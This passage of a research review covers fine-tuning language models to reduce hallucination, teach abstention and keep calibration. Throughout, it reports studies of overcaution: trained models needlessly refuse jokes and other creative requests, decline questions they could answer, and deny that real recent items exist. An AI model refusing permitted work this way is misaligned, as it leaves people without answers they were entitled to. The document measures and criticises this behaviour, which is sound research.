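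Becker and colleagues compared these approaches by training Qwen 3 4B on different versions of the same Open Assistant data. They left out NOVA but included their own method, Evidence Rewrite. It starts from the base model's answers, as FLAME does, but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. They tested each model on 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu prompts. A refusal counts as fully supported in the FActScores, and the numbers of false claims are calculated from the other figures.

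| Training answers | WildHalu FActScore | Biography FActScore | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | False claims in biographies (approx.) | Share supported in biographies given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4 | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 79.4 | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
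| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest scores by a wide margin, but UNIT may be the better choice for someone who wants an answer. In biographies, Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims but also about half of the true ones. UNIT removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones, and its model rarely refused to answer. On WildHalu, the UNIT model also made slightly more true claims than the model trained on the original answers.

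### How much of the gain is refusal

Recall Rewrite raised the FActScore for biographies by 42 points, but more than half of that gain came from credit for refusing to write one. In the biographies the models did write, the share of supported claims rose by 20 points, from 36.0% to 56.2%.

Even the 20-point improvement overstates how much better the writing became, because the model trained with Recall Rewrite mostly refused to write about obscure people, whom the ordinary model got badly wrong. Becker and colleagues also counted claims for the 248 people both models wrote about. The ordinary model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones per biography (49% true), while the model trained with Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56% true). The improvement on the same people was therefore about 8 points.

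These counts also make it possible to estimate what the refusals achieved.

| | False claims avoided (approx.) | True claims lost (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 252 people the model refused to write about | 5,100 | 1,400 |
| 248 people both models wrote about | 1,900 | 1,100 |

The refusals removed between three and four false claims for each true claim lost, a better ratio than the model achieved by shortening its answers. The ordinary model had written a mostly correct biography for only one of the people affected by these refusals, the Brazilian president Lula da Silva.

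On WildHalu, refusal explains much less of the gain. The model declined 55 of the 500 prompts, and leaving refusals out of both averages reduces the gain from 10 points to about 8. But the refusals were less accurate, since for 8 of the 55 subjects, at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims had been true.

### Known facts and examples of refusal

Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims from the training data and adds refusals. Two further experiments help separate the effects of these changes. In one, Becker and colleagues reduced the number of refusals from 302 to 100. In the other, described earlier, they kept 302 refusals and varied only the share of known claims in the remaining answers.

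| Claims needing knowledge in the training answers | Ordinary answers | Refusals in training | Biographies refused | Share supported in biographies given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (Recall Rewrite) | 3,165 | 302 | 252 | 56.2% |
| Known | 3,165 | 100 | 66 | 43.9% |
| Known | 1,777 | 302 | 214 | 51.8% |
| Half known, half unknown | 1,777 | 302 | 13 | 39.5% |
| Unknown | 1,777 | 302 | 4 | 39.1% |

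Recall Rewrite loses its advantage over UNIT on biographies when its training data includes only 100 refusals. Its share of supported claims is then slightly lower than UNIT's, and it makes about 3,000 supported claims, compared with about 5,000 for UNIT. Much of its success therefore comes from the refusals. Questioning the model hasn't been shown to be a better way to choose which claims to cut than using the model's probabilities.

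Refusals alone don't work either, since the same 302 had almost no effect once half the claims in the ordinary answers were unknown. The pattern was the same on WildHalu, where the model refused 97 times when all the claims in those answers were known, 45 times when half were, and 22 times when none were. The share of supported claims fell from 84.7% with all known to 78.7% with half known, and was about the same with none known. On both tests, training on answers with half their claims unknown did nearly as much harm as training on answers with no known claims. No one has tested shares between 50% and 100%, where most real datasets probably lie. This experiment is the strongest evidence that the facts in the answers make the difference, though it covers only one small model and one dataset.

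Whether a refusal is useful also depends on the question. UnknownBench contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in three sets. Some unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some ask about an invented concept, and others are real questions with a noun replaced by a made-up word. Becker and colleagues report what share of the unanswerable questions each model refused and what share of its refusals were justified. The refusal rates for answerable questions below are calculated from those two figures.

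| Unanswerable questions with | Unanswerable refused, ordinary SFT | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, ordinary SFT | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a false premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| an invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| a made-up word in a real question | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused more unanswerable questions in all three sets, but it also refused about twice as many answerable ones. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because a small model can't correctly answer every answerable question. If every refusal of an answerable question counts as an error, the model's overall accuracy rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points in two sets and fell by 1.8 points in the set with false premises. The training mostly made the model more likely to refuse, and only slightly better at identifying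 which questions to refuse.

### Why the base model's own answers did not help

FLAME improved biographies in the original study but not in the comparison by Becker and colleagues. Model size is one likely reason. The method assumes that a base model knows whatever it writes. That assumption is closer to the truth for Llama 2 70B than for Qwen 3 4B, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. Even in the original study, the 7-billion-parameter model gained only about two points from training on its own biographies instead of the better-informed ones.

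A base model can also guess while it writes training answers. It reads several human answers full of confident detail and continues the pattern, so it may supply a date or a job title whether or not it knows one. SFT then trains the model to repeat its own guesses. Evidence Rewrite gives some support to this explanation. In a version that only checked the base model's answers against Wikipedia and removed false statements, 37.8% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 34.0% for FLAME, but the model made only half as many supported claims. Evidence Rewrite's better results in the main comparison came from also having the base model expand its answers before the check.

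The two studies also implemented FLAME differently. Lin and colleagues trained on ten answers to each factual prompt, while Becker and colleagues describe one. A fact the model knows should appear in most of the ten answers, while its guesses should vary, so training may reinforce the known fact more than any single guess. With only one answer, repetition can't separate known facts from guesses. The studies used different tools to sort prompts and score claims, too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

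### The price of fitting the answers

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in fees for the teacher model, or about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, the 939,344 prompts of the Tülu 3 mixture would cost about $12,000, which a company that trains its own models can afford. The estimate leaves out the computing needed to run the base model, which has to give ten answers for every claim that requires knowledge. That came to about 400,000 answers for Recall Rewrite's small dataset. The estimate may also be too low for mixtures with long reasoning or code. Developers would have to repeat part of the work for each new base model, but they could reuse the claims and questions, which account for about two thirds of the fees.

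The quality of the data depends on the teacher, which splits the answers, writes the questions, grades the replies and edits the text. Becker and colleagues found errors at each step. About 5% of the removed claims had support from at least six of the ten answers. Another 19% had no contradicting answer, often because the teacher read the base model's replies too strictly. In one case, the teacher removed a claim about the programming language Rust by rewriting the program in the answer.

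Its worst errors were needless refusals. In 114 of the 302 refusals, the teacher had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge, and in seven it had removed nothing. In one of those seven, the user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. Other refusals were responses to requests for a joke or a drawing made of text characters. The trained model learned from these examples and refused 30 of 541 prompts on a test of detailed instructions, mostly creative ones such as a request for a joke about someone who works at the tax office. Those refusals account for its whole loss on that test. Its average on four general tests, which also cover mathematics and code, fell by only 0.9 points. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when the teacher has removed no claims.

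The loss of detail is harder to correct. The median training answer that wasn't a refusal kept 97% of its length after editing, yet the trained model's biographies shrank from about 30 claims to 18 for the same people, and many of the lost claims were true. Stricter rules for keeping a claim generally gave more accurate models that said less, so adjusting the rule changes the balance between accuracy and detail but doesn't remove the trade-off. The official instruct version of Qwen 3 4B refused almost as many biographies (243) but made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as the model trained with Recall Rewrite. Its developer used far more data and further training stages, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but the result shows that a model of this size can refuse often and still give more detail when it answers.

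## Can supervised examples teach a model to say it does not know?

Supervised examples can teach a model to abstain on much of what it doesn't know, at least when the questions resemble the training examples. The trained model also declines some questions it could have answered. On new kinds of questions, the training sometimes works no better than telling the model to abstain when unsure.

In the basic method, developers ask the model a set of questions before fine-tuning and compare its answers with the correct ones. Where the model was wrong, they change the target response to "I don't know", then run ordinary SFT. The labels have to match the gaps in the model's own knowledge, as Kang and colleagues showed by assigning the same labels at random.

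### R-Tuning

The best-known early version comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. Their main method works as follows:

1. The base model answers every training question once.
2. Software sorts the questions into a "certain" set, which the model got right, and an "uncertain" set, which it got wrong.
3. After the correct answer to each question, the software adds a second question, which asks whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
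4. SFT trains the model on the answers and on these replies.
5. In use, the model answers first and then states whether it is sure, so that software can hold back the unsure answers.

This version of R-Tuning doesn't teach a model to withhold an answer, despite the "I don't know" in the paper's subtitle. It still trains the model on correct answers to unknown questions, which can damage what it already knows, though Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch. They also tried replacing those answers with expressions of uncertainty, and later studies that test R-Tuning usually use this variant.

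Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is 100 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. They trained on half the subjects in a dataset and tested on the other half. On the new subjects, LLaMA 13B scored 77.3 with their method and 64.1 with ordinary SFT on a set of simple facts, and 77.4 and 67.4 on MMLU. Two smaller models scored between 3.5 points lower and 2.3 points higher than with ordinary SFT.

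A second variant doesn't need to know the correct answers to find the gaps. The model answers each question ten times, and software calculates the entropy

u = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer j. Ten identical answers give 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" label. This variant beat the main method in all six comparisons on simple facts but in only two of six on MMLU. One weakness is that it labels a question "sure" if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

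After R-Tuning, LLaMA 7B refused 95–99% of unanswerable questions, such as those about made-up concepts, while the same model refused 18–35% after ordinary SFT. These rates cover only questions that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

### Justified and unjustified refusals

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measure both appropriate and unnecessary refusals. Their prudence score is the model's abstention rate on questions it can't answer correctly. Their over-conservativeness score is the trained model's abstention rate on questions the original model got right. They average the first percentage with 100 minus the second, so a model that always abstains and one that never abstains both score 50.

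"Alignment for Honesty" drew ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several ways of turning these answers into training examples. It tested the resulting models on other TriviaQA questions and on a separate set of questions that people had typed into Google.

| Method | TriviaQA: abstains when it lacks the answer | TriviaQA: abstains on questions it used to get right | Google questions: abstains when it lacks the answer | Google questions: abstains on questions it used to get right |
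|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| "I don't know" if all ten answers were wrong | 47.7% | 9.9% | 31.0% | 9.8% |
| The same, with a phrase about confidence before each known answer | 58.9% | 10.7% | 51.1% | 13.6% |
| All ten answers as separate examples, each wrong one replaced by "I don't know" | 67.7% | 15.9% | 64.7% | 24.4% |

The last method gives the model more information about its own reliability. If the model gets a question right seven times in ten, this method produces seven training examples with answers and three with refusals, while the simpler method produces one example with an answer. The last method led to the most justified refusals, but on the Google questions the model also declined about a quarter of those it used to get right. Its general helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4 rated its responses to other requests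 8.56 out of 10, compared with 8.62 for the original model.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. Llama 2 Chat 7B met this standard on 45% of the test questions. They also trained the model on labels that described the knowledge of two other models of similar size.

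| Model that supplied the labels | Right answers | Justified refusals | Refusals of known questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Even with its own labels, the model refused to answer 43% of known questions. The strict rule also overstates the model's performance, because a question the model gets right nine times in ten counts as unknown, and declining to answer it counts as a success.

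The model refused 61% of the questions it could answer when trained with Mistral's labels, and 81% when trained with Baichuan's. Part of the reason is that these two training sets contained more "I don't know" labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mismatched labels. Still, a refusal dataset made for one model is a poor guide to which questions another can answer. *KARL* (2026) lists the need to question every new model extensively among the main drawbacks of supervised abstention.

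### When abstention is worth its price

Whether a more cautious model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In their PaLM 2-S experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set in which half the facts were Unknown, replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know", and trained the model again. The table converts their percentages into results per 1,000 test questions.

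| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, early stopping | 430 | 570 | 0 |
| "I don't know" labels, early stopping | 363 | 224 | 413 |
| Ordinary answers, 50 epochs | 388 | 612 | 0 |
| "I don't know" labels, 50 epochs | 344 | 212 | 444 |

At early stopping, the relabelled model gave 67 fewer right answers and 346 fewer wrong ones than the ordinary model. If the ordinary model had abstained on the same number of questions (413) at random, it would have lost about 178 right answers. The relabelled model therefore abstained mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong.

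Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. Then the two models score

ordinary: 430 − 570c

relabelled: 363 − 224c

These are equal when c = 67/346, or about 0.19.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Ordinary model | Relabelled model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430 | 363 |
| 0.1 | 373 | 341 |
| 0.5 | 145 | 251 |
| 1 | −140 | 139 |
| 2 | −710 | −85 |

If a right answer earns one point, the ordinary model scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but the relabelled model scores higher once the penalty reaches about 0.2 points. However, 38% of the relabelled model's answers are still wrong, so with a penalty above about 1.6 points, a model that never answered would beat both. Neither model would be good enough for questions about drug doses.

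Relabelling also prevented the decline that came with long training. The relabelled model got 61.8% of its answers right both at early stopping and after 50 epochs, though it answered slightly fewer questions after the longer training. One likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same response for every unknown question, so the model doesn't have to store thousands of new facts.

### Why models refuse questions they could answer

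Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-refusal to two faults in the labels. One is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may know who wrote one novel but not who wrote another, although its internal representations of the two questions are nearly the same. Fine-tuning then trains it to name the first author and to abstain on the second question. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs in several combinations of model and dataset.

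Conflicting labels can produce more refusals than their numbers suggest, because every refusal has the same wording and every answer is different. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a group of similar questions are "I don't know" and the model can't tell which questions they belong to. For a given question, it might divide the other 60% among three authors, with 25%, 20% and 15%. If the software always picks the most likely response, the model will abstain on every question in the group, although most of the labels were answers. (These numbers are invented.)

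The other problem is that the model's knowledge changes during training. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered best, then retested it on the MMLU questions where it had given the correct option a probability below 50%. That probability rose on 69% of them. The model may therefore become able to produce some facts during SFT that it couldn't produce before, while the old "I don't know" labels keep training it to withhold them.

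The proposed remedy, CRaFT, starts with a trial round of training and removes "I don't know" labels from questions on which the model improves. Of the questions the model still gets wrong, it keeps those with the least consistent answers. This should reduce conflicts between labels, but it also gives the model little practice in declining questions it consistently gets wrong.

Chance adds further errors to the labels. A model can guess correctly, or know the answer and fail to give it in the expected format. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove such cases with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether it will answer correctly. If x is the internal state, and the probe has learned the weights w and the constant b, the distance from its dividing line is

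d(x) = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖

Questions near the line are ambiguous, so An and colleagues kept only the 25% of questions farthest from it and used the probe to choose which of those to label "I don't know". On TriviaQA, this raised a combined score for answering and abstaining from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3 8B. These modest gains suggest that noisy labels near the line explain only part of the problem.

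Refusals taught for another purpose can also interfere. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. The models lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers when the safety training came first, but putting the knowledge training first avoided both losses.

### Questions about things that don't exist

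Using invented terms avoids the labelling problem, since no model can have learned facts about them. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) built HypoTermInstruct, a dataset of 11,151 questions, many of which pair a real term with an invented one, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They checked that the 676 invented terms were absent from three search engines and a large collection of pretraining text. The target responses explain the real term and state that the other doesn't exist.

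Their experiment is unusually large, with 400 pairs of training runs. In each pair, one model trained on 68,856 ordinary instruction examples, and the other trained on the same set with about 13% of the examples replaced by HypoTermInstruct. Everything else was the same, including the total number of examples. The table gives the median change in points.

| Model | Questions on invented terms | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
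|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma learned to reject new invented terms, but its biographies hardly became more accurate. Llama improved little on either test. The small gains in FActScore were consistent enough to be statistically significant, and changes in length don't seem to explain them. In their biographies of the singer Liam Payne, both models of one pair wrongly called him an actor. The ordinary model then invented an acting career for him, while the other stopped. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel see this as a sign of a general ability to recognise gaps in knowledge, but they chose the example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score. The average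 gain was below one point, which suggests that this ability, if it exists, rarely affects what the model writes about real people.

Recognizing an invented term may be easier than recognizing a gap in knowledge about something real. Cheng and colleagues found that an instruction in the prompt was enough to make Llama 2 Chat 7B decline 92% of questions about artificial creatures and objects. With the same instruction, the model justifiably refused only 42% of a set of real questions, although it lacked a reliable answer to 75% of them. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that researchers don't know whether behavior on invented concepts predicts behavior on rare real ones.

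HypoTermInstruct teaches models to say "this term doesn't exist" rather than "I don't know this term". *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) shows the danger of such denials with questions about recent additions to the video game *Minecraft*. Asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B answered that the item wasn't recognised and would therefore give 0. The game added the item after the model was trained, and the right answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as an error, because a model can't infer that something doesn't exist from never having seen it. Nobody has tested whether HypoTermInstruct makes these denials more common. On real terms in its own test, it increased how often models claimed to lack information by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, but those terms were familiar enough for larger models to explain.

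An earlier paper, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), applies a similar idea to models that read images. Its dataset, LRV-Instruction, contains 400,000 instructions about images, written by GPT-4. Some deliberately mention an object that isn't in the picture, describe a visible object incorrectly or include a false fact, and the target responses correct the mistake. Fine-tuning on this data reduced hallucination in two models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, and a balanced mix of correct and incorrect instructions worked best. This task is easier in one respect than answering from memory about an unfamiliar name, because the model can check most of the false instructions against the image.

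### New subjects and new wording

The comparison by An and colleagues also shows how well abstention training carries over to other question sets, since they trained only on TriviaQA and tested on three others. The score combines how well a model answers the questions it originally knew with how well it abstains on the rest. "Relabelled" means ordinary SFT with "I don't know" as the target answer for questions the model got wrong.

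| Test | Llama 3 8B, prompt only | Llama 3 8B, relabelled | Qwen3 8B, prompt only | Qwen3 8B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 63.2 | 75.0 |
| Google questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Science exam questions | 10.4 | 63.5 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 23.8 | 25.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 |

The training helped both models on TriviaQA, but elsewhere it made a large difference only for Llama on science questions, where the untrained model had almost never abstained when it should have. On the Google questions, Llama's score for abstaining rose from 56.3 to 78.1, while its score for answering fell from 61.4 to 47.0. It abstained more often but was no better overall at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. An and colleagues' filtered data gave scores 0.5 to 5.3 points higher than plain relabelling in all six of these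 new tests.

*KARL* argues that transfer is poor because models memorise specific patterns of refusal during SFT instead of learning to judge what they know. *HypoTermQA* (2024) reached a similar view after finding that most models that caught more invented terms also rejected more real ones. Becker and colleagues' results with Recall Rewrite also fit this view, since the training made refusals more frequent on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

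Researchers can test whether wording triggers the refusals by changing the information in a training example and little else. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a reasoning model on a single mathematics problem about a payphone, which was unsolvable because the sentence giving the initial rate was missing. The model then abstained more on other unanswerable questions. Training on the same problem with only that sentence restored did not have this effect, so the model had learned from the missing information and not from the problem's vocabulary. This is good evidence that abstention can depend on more than wording, but it comes from a different training method, in which a copy of the model acts as the teacher. Missing information in a question is also easier for a model to detect than a gap in its own memory.

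With plain SFT, changing a small share of the examples can change how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced the responses in 2.5% of the training examples with abstentions. They chose examples that a mathematical estimate had linked to abstention, which worked better than choosing at random. All four models they tested, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then abstained more on questions nobody knows the answer to, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. Removing the chosen examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect. In some runs, the extra abstention faded as training continued.

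A model that learns to decline questions nobody can answer may not learn to admit when it merely lacks a fact. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that more accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information but worse on questions about events after their training. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining on average, and Thakur and colleagues likewise found no significant link between abstention and model size or release date among 27 models. A developer who wants a model to admit several kinds of ignorance will probably need training examples of each, together with similar questions that the model can answer.

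## What does instruction tuning do to a model's confidence?

Instruction tuning usually makes a model overconfident. Its accuracy rises a little, but the probabilities it assigns to its answers, including wrong ones, rise more. Supervised fine-tuning alone can cause this, and later training often changes confidence further. Software that looks for hallucinations among low-confidence answers may then miss more hallucinations.

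### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose that a model gives 20 answers, which fall into two bins:

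| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Total (ECE) | 20 | 13 | | | 0.13 |

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. If the model above gave all 20 answers a confidence of 65%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC for the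 answers in the table is 0.63, compared with the chance level of 0.5 that a constant confidence of 65% would give.

Many methods for catching hallucinations depend on this ranking. When confidence is low, the software withholds the answer, searches for a document or passes the question to a larger model. Confidence can be measured from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or from the model's own words, such as "I am 80% sure". These two measures can disagree, and most users see only the words.

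### Base and instruct models compared

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their instruct versions. In the first test, the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the paper used the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.8% with instruction tuning, while average expected calibration error (ECE) more than tripled, from 0.062 to 0.193. The paper reports these increases as 3.7% and 13.1%, meaning percentage points.

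The size of the effect varied widely. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase was about 0.09.

The researchers ran the instruct models with and without the chat template to test whether the conversational format caused the loss of calibration. The template added only 2.7 points to ECE, so most of the loss came from the training. The researchers also tried three ways of asking the models directly for their confidence. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

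| Source of confidence | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Tuning made calibration worse on every measure. The stated confidences look especially poor partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options, so three quarters of the judgements concerned wrong answers, and a model that habitually expresses high confidence does badly on such a test.

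Instruction tuning also seems to make models more certain of their wrong answers. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used the six-attempt test described earlier to find questions that a model could answer but got wrong under a different prompt. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token. About a fifth of these errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the base model Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in its instruct version.

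A detector with a cutoff suited to the base model would therefore miss more errors after tuning. Certainty in right answers may rise too, so developers can move the cutoff. Simhi and colleagues found the best cutoff for each model separately and counted the errors above it. For Mistral, the share of errors above the cutoff rose from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA but fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on a second set of questions. Tuning thus changed overall confidence more consistently than it changed how many errors a well-adjusted detector would miss. Both before and after tuning, the detector would miss many errors on questions the model could answer correctly.

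### Higher confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense also found that instruct models give an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own, which they call an ownership bias. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, the assistant's turn raised confidence by 16 points when they measured it by the probability of "true", 18 points when they used stated percentages and 27 points when they used stated levels.

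The researchers inserted each of the four options into the assistant's turn, including options the model would not have chosen, so the bias can't come from the model having worked out the answer. They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. SFT could teach this, since most target responses present their content as correct, but the study did not test models after SFT alone. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for some of the gap in stated confidence.

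The result is unexpected given sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which would raise confidence in the user's answer. It also suggests an easy remedy. Software can copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence rating. This improved calibration on MMLU, but much of the overconfidence remained. The confidences for four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's.

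GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher for answers in its own turn. Outsiders have little information about the calibration of most commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### How much of this is due to SFT?

Comparing base and instruct models can't separate the effect of SFT from that of later training stages. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA after each stage.

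| OLMo 2 7B after | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| RL | 0.212 | 0.205 |

The base model's token probabilities were the best calibrated of the four versions, so their calibration began to decline with SFT and kept declining afterwards. Stated confidence improved over the same stages. Two studies would therefore reach opposite conclusions about later training if one measured only token probabilities and the other only stated confidence.

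The information needed for good calibration also remained available. Tan and colleagues gave the final model's answers to the base model and used the probabilities it assigned to those tokens as the confidence. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.212 to 0.027. It roughly halved on three harder question sets, but substantial overconfidence remained.

There is a theoretical reason to expect SFT to harm calibration less than DPO or RL does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that is 70% confident in a group of answers of which only 60% are right. Lowering its confidence in that group would reduce the ordinary training loss, so a well-trained model should not have this gap. The argument applies to pretraining and SFT, which use the same loss, but not to DPO or RL. The experiments measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers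 that agreed in meaning. The Mistral 7B base model and a version trained with SFT were both better calibrated than a version trained with SFT and then DPO.

A model can be calibrated in this sense and still guess every time. In the birthday example, a model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, although nearly all its answers are false.

The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Instruction datasets differ from the exams researchers use to test models, and a model trained for several epochs can assign probabilities near 1 to answers it has memorised. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve ways of computing confidence and found that their usefulness for rejecting wrong answers could change considerably from one epoch of training to the next.

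When the training questions match the test, SFT can repair calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) further trained a Qwen3 4B instruct model by three methods on the same data from seven tasks, then tested it on those tasks. The data also trained the model to judge whether its own answers were correct.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
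| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| RL | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues attribute overconfidence to RL and DPO, but neither increased expected calibration error (ECE) in this experiment. The starting model had already been through RL, so the experiment is clearer evidence that overconfidence can be repaired than of what originally caused it.

The repair made confidence more useful for deciding when to look something up. The researchers had each model answer TriviaQA questions from memory and retrieve documents only if its confidence fell below a threshold. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its retrievals only from 25% to 31% of questions. This gave developers little control over the balance between fewer retrievals and higher accuracy. After SFT, the same change increased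 retrievals from 2% to 84% of questions. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always retrieving them.

Studies of reasoning models give no simple ranking of SFT and RL either. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one Qwen 2.5 instruct model on the same mathematics problems and had each write many solutions per test problem. Restricting the vote to the most confident tenth of the solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% after RL but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% after SFT. However, confidence during the reasoning was most useful in the SFT model, where software could use it to abandon poor solutions early. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), RL lowered ECE but made confidence less useful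 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a stage of SFT on calibration before RL improved both.

### Label smoothing

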